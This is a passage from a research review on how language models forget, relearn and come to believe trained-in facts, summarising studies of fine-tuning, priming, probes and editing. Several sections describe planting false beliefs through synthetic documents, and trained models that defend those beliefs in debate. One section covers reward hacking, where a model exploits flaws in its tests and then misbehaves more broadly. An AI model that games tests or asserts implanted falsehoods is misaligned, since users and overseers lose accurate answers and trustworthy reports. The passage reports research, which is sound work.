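|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on the original fact by an average of 37.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 29 to 46). The form of the original fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points, and the true effect could well be zero. A hand check of 60 answers found seven grading errors, and correcting them changed the average gain from 37.6 to 37.8 points.

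So training a fact in more carefully can't protect it, because its survival depends on later updates, which other people may prepare for other purposes. For example, a company might train a model on a new travel policy with dozens of varied texts, and another department might later add a price list by repeating each line. Based on these results, the model would probably lose the travel policy.

The scoring counted only questions that the model answered correctly right after learning the original fact, in whichever form the fact came. This keeps differences in initial learning out of the comparison, but not general damage to the model. For the same experiment, the earlier version reports that models whose later facts came as repeated statements also got much worse at answering with the fact in the prompt, by 45.5 points compared with the other group. Much of the 37.6-point effect may therefore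 come from a general loss of the ability to answer questions rather than from forgetting one particular fact.

### What remains of a forgotten fact

A model that fails every question about a fact may still have kept something of it. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to a plain statement $s$ of each fact at three points: in the original model, just after it learned the fact, and at the end of the sequence. The share of the increase that remains is

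$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{end}}(s) - \log p_{\text{original}}(s)}{\log p_{\text{learned}}(s) - \log p_{\text{original}}(s)}$$

An $R$ of 1 means that the whole increase remains, and 0 means that the statement is as improbable as it was before training. Counting each fact in each run separately, there were 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. The median $R$ in these cases was 0.69. Only three cases from training on varied examples met the same condition, too few to say much about.

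The logarithm makes this trace look larger than it is. If an invented statement's log-probability rises from −40 to −5 when the model learns it and falls to −16 by the end, the statement has kept 69 percent of the increase but is about 60,000 times less probable than it was just after the model learned it. Some of the increase is also not specific to the fact. All twenty statements are in a similar style, and statements the model had never trained on became more probable too. In the earlier version of the paper, the remaining share is 57 percent after subtracting that drift. The model evidently retains something specific to the fact, which fits the idea that later training takes over the route from the question to the fact without erasing the fact.

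If so, a model might relearn a forgotten fact faster than a new one. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with several hundred invented facts. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the right answer, another saw the same names and answer words without the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer. The copies then trained on the same stream of other facts until they had partly forgotten the first ones. The copy that had learned the right answer relearned it faster than the copy that had only seen the words, and needed about 18 percent fewer updates than learning a fact from scratch. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage.

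O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite in their earlier version, where relearning a forgotten fact used the whole training budget and learning a new one took eight steps. However, they tested only three forgotten facts, and the model failed completely on all of them, whereas Zhou's models had kept part of the right answer. What remains of a forgotten fact may help relearning when the model can still produce part of the answer, and not help at all when newer facts have replaced it, but three facts are too few to establish this.

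### Putting the facts back in the prompt

The most reliable way to recover a forgotten fact was to supply it again as text. After training the model on twenty facts with varied examples, O'Neill and colleagues put the statement of each fact in the prompt and asked the application and composition questions again. Strict accuracy was 77 percent. For facts the model had never trained on, accuracy with the statement in the prompt fell only from 83.3 to 73.9 percent over the whole sequence, so continued training mostly preserved the model's ability to read a fact and use it. A developer who keeps the statements for this purpose could have put them in the prompt from the start instead of training on them.

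Facts in the weights were also hard to combine, as Dai and colleagues found with genes and drugs. In the earlier version, O'Neill and colleagues wrote pairs of invented facts into a model and asked 47 questions that need both facts of a pair. The model got 32 percent right with both facts in its weights and 91 percent with both in its prompt. When asked to state a fact it could answer questions about, it got the content right 34 percent of the time. This would explain why prompting a model to write down what it knows before answering didn't help much here. Feeding the model's own recollections back to it closed only about a sixth of the gap, while supplying the true statements instead brought accuracy to 63 percent. A model that had learned one unrelated fact scored 66 percent with the statements in its prompt, so a single update had already lowered accuracy on these questions by about 25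 points.

### How far the results carry

O'Neill and colleagues matched the number of training steps in the crossed experiment, but not how far those steps moved the model. A model eventually has nothing left to learn from two repeated sentences, but AdamW, the usual training algorithm, scales up small gradients, so it can keep moving the weights when the loss is close to zero. Some of the benefit of varied examples may therefore come from smaller or less lopsided updates. The earlier version gives some support for this, since damage to general ability rose almost in step with the change in the model's output across sixteen training methods (rank correlation 0.95). But the penalty added to training on the repeated statements preserved general ability without bringing the output any closer to the original model's, so the change in output can't be the only cause.

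Most of the invented facts contradict common knowledge, for example by describing a metal that melts in the cold, and this may have made them easier to retain. When O'Neill and colleagues compared such facts with neutral ones in their earlier version, retention after twenty updates was 12 points lower for the neutral facts. They had expected the opposite, and the two groups had different questions, which may not have been equally hard. If the difference is real, the model would retain ordinary news less well than the headline figure of 46 percent suggests. The facts also differ from most cases of concept drift because the model has a general belief about metals but no earlier answer about the metal Zorvathine to replace.

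Training on varied examples also reduced the model's general ability. Its average score on a set of general tests fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent over the twenty facts. A developer would not release a model that had lost this much in exchange for twenty new facts. The lost ability explains only a small part of the wrong answers about earlier facts, since the model answered 77 percent of the harder questions correctly when the statements were in its context.

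## What training on new facts does to the rest of the model's knowledge

O'Neill and colleagues measured damage beyond the invented facts, as their model also got worse at general tests. Developers need to know what an update does to the many facts that a deployed model knows and the update never mentions. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained small models in which they could check every old fact, and found that many of the facts the models seemed to lose were still in the weights.

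### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Like Allen-Zhu and Li, the researchers used invented biographies, with six facts per person. They randomly split the possible answers for each kind of fact in half, then drew the answers for the 2,000 people in group A from one half and those for the 2,000 people in group B from the other. Hometowns in group A might include Boston but never Lima, which was in group B's half. The researchers trained the model on both groups together until its recall was perfect, then on biographies of 500 new people, without any of the old ones.

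When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers came only from group B's half, recall of group B held up at first, but recall of group A dropped sharply. In a standard transformer, recall of group A fell from 100 to 53 percent within 30 training steps. It then climbed back to 93 percent, although the model was still training only on new people, before gradually declining to about 75 percent. In a transformer with only attention steps, which the researchers used for most of their analysis, recall of group A fell to 12 percent.

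The training data can't have brought the old facts back, because none of it mentions group A. At the low point of the collapse, the attention-only model still ranked the right answer above every other answer in group A's half for 86 percent of the facts. If asked for the hometown of someone from Boston, for example, it would have ranked Boston above every other town in that half but below a town from the other half.

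### A small memory that forgets in the same way

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a network that stores pairs of keys and values. The key stands for the question, such as a person's name and the kind of fact asked for, and the value is the answer. Fact $i$ has the key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The unit vector $\mu$ is the same in every key and represents what the questions have in common, such as the words "The hometown of". The vector $e_i$ is a random direction specific to fact $i$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, each key is $0.55\mu + 0.84e_i$. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two keys is about $\alpha$.

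The network multiplies the key by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden state, $h_i = W_1k_i$. It then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, a step called normalization that is standard in transformers. A second matrix $W_2$ turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

Suppose the network takes one training step on $n$ new facts. For each new fact $b$, let $\delta_b$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the fact's hidden state, in other words its error. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the first matrix by

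$$\Delta W_1 = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{b} \delta_b\, k_b^{\top}$$

Multiplying this change by the key of an old fact $a$ shows how far the old fact's hidden state moves:

$$\Delta h_a = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{b} (k_b^{\top}k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\eta\,\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average error of the new facts. The result doesn't depend on which old fact $a$ is, so all the old hidden states move together by the same vector, the common shift. A new fact gets the same push plus a correction of its own, because the dot product of its key with itself is 1:

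$$\Delta h_b \approx -\eta\left(\alpha\,\bar\delta + \frac{1}{n}\,\delta_b\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and 1,000 new facts, the shared push has weight 0.3 and each fact's own correction has weight 0.001. The network therefore learns what the new facts have in common long before it learns any individual fact.

Early in training, the new facts about group B have in common that their answers all come from the same half of the possible answers. The network spreads its guesses over both halves when it sees an unfamiliar person, so the correction for every error includes a push towards group B's half. If the new answers come from both halves, these pushes mostly cancel.

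The shift raises the score of every answer in group B's half by roughly the same amount, whatever the question. Suppose the right answer to a question about group A scores 5, the next best answer in group A's half scores 2, and the best answer in group B's half scores 1. Adding 5 to every score in group B's half puts its best answer ahead of the right one, 6 to 5, but leaves the order within group A's half unchanged. Accuracy on questions about group B falls little, because the scores of the right answer and its closest rivals rise by about the same amount.

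### Why the shift reverses

Let $s$ be the length of the shift and $\sigma$ the length of the part of a hidden state that is specific to its fact. After normalization, the specific part makes up $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ of the total length. This fraction is 1 without a shift, 0.71 when the shift is as long as the specific part, and 0.45 when it is twice as long. A growing shift therefore shrinks the part of the normalized state that distinguishes one fact from another.

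At first this lowers the loss, because the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, and making them smaller does less harm. Once the network has learned the new facts, their specific parts point to the right answers, and the loss falls if they get larger. Training then shrinks the shift. Treating all the new facts as alike, Palit and colleagues derive

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

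where $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state. The quantity $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is the advantage that the shared direction gives the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is the advantage that the specific parts give them. Early on, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ negative, so both terms make the shift grow. Later $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is close to zero and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is positive, so the shift shrinks, for the old facts as well as the new. Without normalization the equation reduces to $ds/dt = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$. Nothing then pulls the shift back, and in simulations the old facts never returned.

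The timing in the transformer fits this explanation. Across the learning rates and batch sizes tested, the collapse reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but always when the model had learned between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

Recovery is incomplete because the pull on the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear, and because $W_2$ keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. The slow erosion happens because the random parts of two keys are not exactly perpendicular. In the 128 dimensions of the small memory, their dot product is typically about ±0.09, so each new fact nudges each old one a little. These nudges differ from fact to fact, and no later step undoes them. When the network got a fact from group A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that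 of a random new fact.

### Undoing the collapse

If the shift causes the collapse, subtracting it should restore accuracy on the old facts. The researchers averaged the change in answer scores over all old facts of the same kind and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. In the standard transformer, this raised accuracy at the lowest point of the collapse from 53 to 99 percent, and in the attention-only model it left only the slow decline.

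Old facts still erode when the collapse is prevented. In the small memory, blocking every change along the shared direction during training removed the collapse, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45 percent of the old facts, against 51 percent without the intervention. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the training also raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent.

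The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 422 facts it had learned from ordinary text, such as who makes a product. They trained it either on 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, or on real products whose makers it didn't know. They chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones. They also took the change in each weight matrix from its original values and removed the largest component that is one column multiplied by one row. According to the theory, this component accounts for most of the shift at the start. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which was 87 for the old facts before the new training.

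| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, component removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random component of the same size made no difference to the old facts. Removing the largest component restored most of them, but at step 400 it also erased more than half of what the model had learned about the invented people, which the update was meant to teach. Removing the largest component was still better than stopping training earlier. When the edited model knew 66 percent of the new products, it recalled 79 percent of the old facts, compared with 72 percent for the unedited model when it knew as many new products.

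The old facts partly recovered as training went on when the new facts were about invented people, but never when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of maker, as a car's name points to a carmaker, so the shift keeps helping the model choose among the new answers and training doesn't reverse it. An invented name gives no clue to a randomly assigned employer. This explanation is tentative, because the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways and the experiment used a single small model. If it is right, recovery will be rare in practice, because real news contains many such clues.

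So a developer can't tell from a single test after an update whether the model has erased an old fact or only lost access to it. The traces of forgotten facts that O'Neill and colleagues found also suggest lost access.

### False answers after training on unfamiliar facts

A model that has lost access to a fact usually gives a wrong answer instead of "I don't know", which researchers call hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a common conjecture that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about people, places and works drawn from Wikidata.

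They first had to find out what the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and each time collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. A fact counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as happened with 36 percent of the questions. It counted as highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and as maybe known if it was right with only some of them. For example, when asked for the capital of the Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan.

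The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training set. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the other questions fell in a nearly straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,f_{\text{known}} - 8.3\,f_{\text{unknown}}$$

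Here $f_{\text{known}}$ and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. Once the model has learned the whole set, the formula gives 44.2 percent if all the facts were known and 36.4 percent if half were unknown. The formula explains 86 percent of the variation. On kinds of facts that never appeared in training, the two effects were less than half as large, at 3.2 and −3.0.

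The next table shows accuracy, in percent, when the training set contained facts of only one kind. Accuracy was measured either when performance on a validation set was best or after 50 passes through the data.

| Training facts | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test facts, stopped early | Highly known test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
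| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After full training on unknown facts, the model failed on 44 percent of the questions it had reliably answered before. Gekhman and colleagues propose stopping training early or filtering out the unknown facts. Either would suit a developer who is fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, but not one who is updating a model's knowledge, because a model stopped early has learned only a small fraction of the unknown facts and filtering removes them. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), later controlled studies found the same rise in false answers in long-form writing and in models trained to follow instructions.

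### Why unfamiliar facts do more harm than familiar ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied small models as they learned the biographies of 64,000 invented people. As soon as the models began to recall facts about these people, they also began to give confident false answers about people absent from their training data, though with somewhat less confidence than about the people in it. A model trained on a new person therefore has to correct a confident wrong guess.

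When the researchers fine-tuned such a model on new people, its recall of the old ones dropped sharply within about a hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped recall recover but did not prevent the drop. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the model's earlier training did not cause the drop. For 120,000 such people, accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent. The harm thus comes from facts that are new to the model, and further training on partly learned facts is fairly safe.

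*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations for the false answers. Training may teach the model to answer whether or not it knows, the new facts may use up limited storage, or they may interfere with old facts that have similar representations. The researchers invented up to a million places and trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to give a country for each. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned all of them, but its accuracy on real facts it had known fell by 39 points after training on a million realistic names, compared with at most 4 points after training on a million codes.

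Both sets trained the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places, and both took up storage, so only interference explains the gap. The researchers also made names that were partly code. With 10,000 places for each kind of name, the model forgot more when the names were closer to real cities in its internal vectors before training. The loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the partly coded names, and 10.3 for realistic names. Their explanation is similar to the one for the small memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for every other place towards Greece, in proportion to the dot product of that place's key with Bergadena's, so the model may come to place Milan in Greece. Real updates are about people, companies and towns with ordinary names, so they are more like Bergadena than like a random code.

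Kaplan and colleagues also tested remedies on a set of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The table's last column gives accuracy on known facts that the model did not train on.

| Training method | New facts learned | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none in the set | 96% |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 95% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, attention weights only | 1% | 93% |
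| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | 91% |

Here the program adds a self-distillation loss to the ordinary loss. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, saved after one pass on known facts. A frozen teacher also gave O'Neill and colleagues their best result. LoRA and penalties on the size of the weight changes protected the old facts much less, leaving accuracy on them between 78 and 84 percent.

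The model had not already learned the new facts in this test. Under concept drift, the frozen copy often gives the old answer with high confidence, so training the model to match it would work against the correction. A developer could leave out the self-distillation loss for the facts that have changed, but the experiments don't include this.

### Shared wording spreads the damage

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested which questions lose the most accuracy when a model is fine-tuned on new facts. They first taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the birth year, death year, field of study and university of 2,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these four kinds of fact, but for one kind, the questions covered only people who were not in the earlier training. Accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than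 half, even for people who were in the earlier training. It fell by less on the other three kinds and on real facts from Wikidata. A small number of unknown facts reduced accuracy much more when the fine-tuning set had no known facts of the same kind.

Training the model on reasoning tasks with unknown facts also lowered its scores on variants of those tasks. Scores fell 25.6 points on the same task, 18.8 on variants with similar wording and the same meaning, and 16.6 on variants with similar wording and a different meaning. When the wording was different, they fell only 6.7 points if the meaning was the same and 5.9 if it was different, so shared words mattered far more than shared meaning. This fits the small memory, in which the shift reaches an old fact through whatever its key has in common with the new ones. Tests of an updated model should therefore include old questions phrased like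 the new training text.

The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Dang and colleagues found that models trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the person's name in the question, and that accuracy fell as attention to the name did. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed very stable during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the same forgetting in a toy network with no attention. When Dang and colleagues penalized changes in the output of the attention layers, accuracy on the real facts improved, but attention to the names in those questions fell further. The penalty may have worked by limiting what the layers add to the model's vectors. Palit and colleagues traced 84 percent of the shift in their attention-only model to the weights that control what the layers add, and 11 percent to the weights that determine where attention goes.

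Dang and colleagues propose finishing the training with some known facts. When these made up the last 20 percent of the training data, accuracy on known people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random helped much less. However, the researchers trained for only three passes by default, and the model needed about twenty to learn most of the unknown facts. The remedy may therefore have repaired an early collapse without showing whether the new facts would survive this final stage of training.

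### One new text, many changed answers

Training on a single text can also change a model's answers on other subjects. In the Google DeepMind study *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on a short story that ends by linking joy with the color vermilion. Afterwards the models were more likely to call sand, polluted water and human skin vermilion. The researchers call this priming, after the psychological effect in which exposure to one thing influences the response to a related one.

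They built a dataset called Outlandish, with 1,320 short texts written mostly by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text ends in one of twelve keywords, three each for colors, places, jobs and foods, such as vermilion, Tajikistan, electrician and haggis. There are 110 texts per keyword in eleven styles, ranging from plain facts through tall tales and false encyclopedia entries to randomly shuffled words. In each run the model trained on one of these texts, which took one of the eight places in every batch for 20 to 40 steps, alongside ordinary training data. The researchers then measured the keyword's probability after phrases on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is":

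$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over phrases of}\; \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{phrase})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{phrase})}$$

If the probability of "vermilion" after the phrase about sand rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, even though the model would still nearly always name another color. The score is therefore more sensitive than a count of wrong answers. In some cases, though, the keyword did replace an answer the model had been fairly sure of. The effect was much weaker for phrases on other themes, such as jobs or countries when the text was about a color.

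The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave, before training, to the keyword at the end of the text. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The link can't be due only to rare words having more room to rise in probability, because it also appears among the 110 texts that share a keyword, and the keyword's starting probabilities after the test phrases are the same for all of them. Three exposures to a text, twenty training steps apart, were enough to produce the link. When the researchers put the text in the prompt instead, the link was much weaker.

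The mechanism is still unknown. In PaLM 2, priming increased as the model memorized the text, as one would expect if surprising words require larger changes to the weights. In Llama and Gemma, priming and memorization did not increase together.

Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming. One, the "stepping-stone" method, rewrites the text so that other words lead up to the surprising one. For example, the claim that a ripe banana is vermilion becomes a description of a bright red-orange color, "more accurately described as vermilion". On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this method lowered the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Simply rewording the text or adding the claim's consequences reduced priming less.

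The other method, "ignore-topk", compares the weights before and after training and cancels the largest 8 percent of the changes. In PaLM 2, it reduced the priming score by a median of 96 percent, while the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. The method resembles removing the largest component in OLMo, which also reduced side effects but made the model lose many of its new facts. PaLM 2 may have kept what it learned because its test was easier, since it only had to complete a single text it had just seen, in the same words.

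In the earlier prime minister example, the old model gave "Keir" a probability of 0.02, well above the threshold, so that update should cause little priming. The name of a newly elected mayor whom the model has never read about would have a probability far below the threshold. Stepping stones probably wouldn't help much with such a name, because describing a town doesn't make an arbitrary surname more predictable the way describing red-orange does for "vermilion".

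## Whether a model treats a trained-in fact as true

A model can learn to state a new fact without relying on it, as Li and Goyal's models did. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *Believe It or Not*, using false claims that the model could not have learned as facts in its original training. They use "deeply believed" to mean only that the model uses a claim in distantly related questions, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents ordinary knowledge.

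### Implanting a false claim

The 24 claims fall into four kinds, depending on how much they conflict with what the model learned earlier:

| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV league in 2022 | With reports of the event |
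| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | With expert knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | With basic science |

For each claim, the researchers prepared several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They then implanted the claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways.

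For the prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 texts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For editing, they split the description into single-sentence facts and applied AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME and MEMIT. The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented documents that treat the claim as true. A language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them to match the description better. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens for a single claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

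The web pages are included because models trained on the invented documents alone brought up the claim where it didn't belong. For example, a question about careers in health policy prompted a remark about the drug Relyvrio. Mixing in web text reduced this, and so did putting a fixed tag before each invented document and leaving the tag out of the loss. Even with these changes, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than they had before this training.

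### Distant questions

One of the false claims is that cakes should bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to do work that depends on the temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven, and to answer questions about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial kitchens. They also asked for numerical estimates several steps away from the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

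Llama used the claims in all three kinds of question when they were in a prompt or when it had trained on the documents, though it used egregious falsehoods less often. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one aspect of a claim and leaving the rest. This may be partly because the method links one subject to one object, while the claims were whole stories.

More varied documents helped, as more varied biographies did for Allen-Zhu and Li. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more different prompts to write them hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved the answers to distantly related ones.

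The results for events after the cutoff are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and trained the model on false claims that they had not happened. The model already treated those claims as likely, so its answers often agreed with them before any training.

### Challenge and self-criticism

Models prompted with the claim and models trained on the documents gave similar results until someone questioned the claim. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim. In a third, it debated Claude 4 Sonnet, which argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on the documents mostly kept it.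 In debates, the trained models cited the invented evidence and tried to persuade Claude.

Models were less consistent in treating egregiously false claims as true. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It had learned to apply the law while retaining what it knew about gravity, and which of the two it used depended on the form of the question.

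Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. More reasoning did not consistently reduce its belief in the claims, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

### Reading the model's internal state

A model might act on a claim while still representing it as false. To check, the researchers trained a probe on Llama's internal vectors for 200 true and false statements about general knowledge. A probe of this kind takes the vector $h$ at the last token of a statement and computes

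$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. A claim passed if the probe rated the false version true and the true version false. Most claims passed, whether they came from the prompt or from the documents, and the egregious ones were again the exception.

The researchers then ran a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 20 false and 20 true facts into the model and added 20 facts that it already knew. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe identified most of the false facts, but it failed on all the events after the cutoff and on three of the five events before it. For those events, the researchers found no single direction in the vectors that separated implanted claims from real knowledge.

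The probe may flag a trained-in fact even if the model treats it as true. The invented documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have detected that difference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found evidence that Qwen3-8B treats a false fact in its prompt as false. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a vector in the middle of the model makes more likely in the output, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The count was far above normal when the unmodified model had a false fact in its prompt. It stayed low in a model trained on documents about that fact, although that model still treated other false facts as false. Slocum and colleagues had found that their standard probe classified prompted claims as true, but they used a much larger model and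 the most persuasive of 20 prompts, whereas Sutradhar and Roger gave only a short statement of the fact inside a tag.

Unlike a trained model, the unmodified Qwen model also almost always named the prompt as the source when it went along with a false fact there. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure, because they want a model that treats any fact in the tag as its own knowledge. They therefore trained Qwen on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the share of answers that followed the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 percent to 86 percent with 10,000 training facts. When challenged, the model still abandoned the fact more often than models trained on that single fact.

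Naming the source helps users who want current answers, because they can check it. Backing down when challenged is a weakness, though, because a user who has read an old web page may well insist that the new answer is wrong.

### Reasons for doubt

*Believe It or Not* measures how a model behaves immediately after training on one claim, and later results suggest that its tests can overstate how well the method works. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training often start to misbehave in other ways too, presumably because their original training text links cheating to bad character. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable and useful, and the model then passed tests adapted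 from *Believe It or Not*. But when further training taught it to reward hack, it also began to misbehave in other ways, more so than a model that had never seen the documents.

The same method did work when the documents created a new link between reward hacking and a particular style of ethical reasoning. Later training then produced that style along with the hacking. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association at this scale but have trouble overriding one. They tested one model and one kind of behavior, so the conclusion may not hold for ordinary facts. If it does, documents would have trouble correcting for concept drift, where there is always an old answer to override.

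*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that implanted beliefs, like any others, may be role-play or appear only in some contexts, and that checking whether the implanting worked is as hard as finding out what an ordinary model believes. But Slocum and colleagues compared their trained models with one told to pretend a claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions and badly when told to scrutinise its answers, so simple pretence doesn't account for their results.

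The training can also make a model worse at judging other things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and some invented names, were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, while their scores on general tests barely changed. Training on true news might not have this effect.

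### Which corrections are hard

Whether a model comes to treat a claim as true depends largely on the probability it gave the claim before training. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false answers on multiple-choice questions, and this explained around 60 percent of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less. A developer could take the same probability measurement before an update to find the facts that need the most work. In the vermilion experiments by Sun and colleagues, a low starting probability also predicted that a new text would have a larger effect on unrelated answers, so the hardest facts to teach may also disturb those answers the most.

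Models came to believe plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and repeated training on a small set also worked. Belief in egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000 documents. For one egregious claim, belief measured with open-ended questions was 80 percent after training on 40,000 different documents but 50 percent after training repeatedly on 2,000. Across models with 1 to 72 billion weights, belief stayed level or rose with size.

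Most news is easy for a model to treat as true because it fits what the model already knows, as a change of prime minister fits everything else it knows about Britain. The new threshold for high blood pressure is harder. Decades of textbooks, trial reports and patient leaflets use the old one, so a model might give 130/80 when asked for the definition and still treat a patient with 135/85 as healthy. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) found a similar gap with false statements about capital cities. A model that named the right capital did not always make the right decision when the decision depended on it.

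### The old fact underneath an edit

Editing looked the weakest of the three methods, and Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, offer a reason. They suspected that ROME and MEMIT leave the original fact in the model and only stop it from coming out. To test this, they looked for a set of positions in the edited weight matrix $\hat W$ that every edit depends on. A mask $K$ has a 0 at those positions and a 1 everywhere else, and the masked matrix is

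$$W_{\text{masked}} = \hat W \odot K$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, so the masked weights become zero. For an edit that replaced the original answer $o$ with $o^*$, the mask's training minimises

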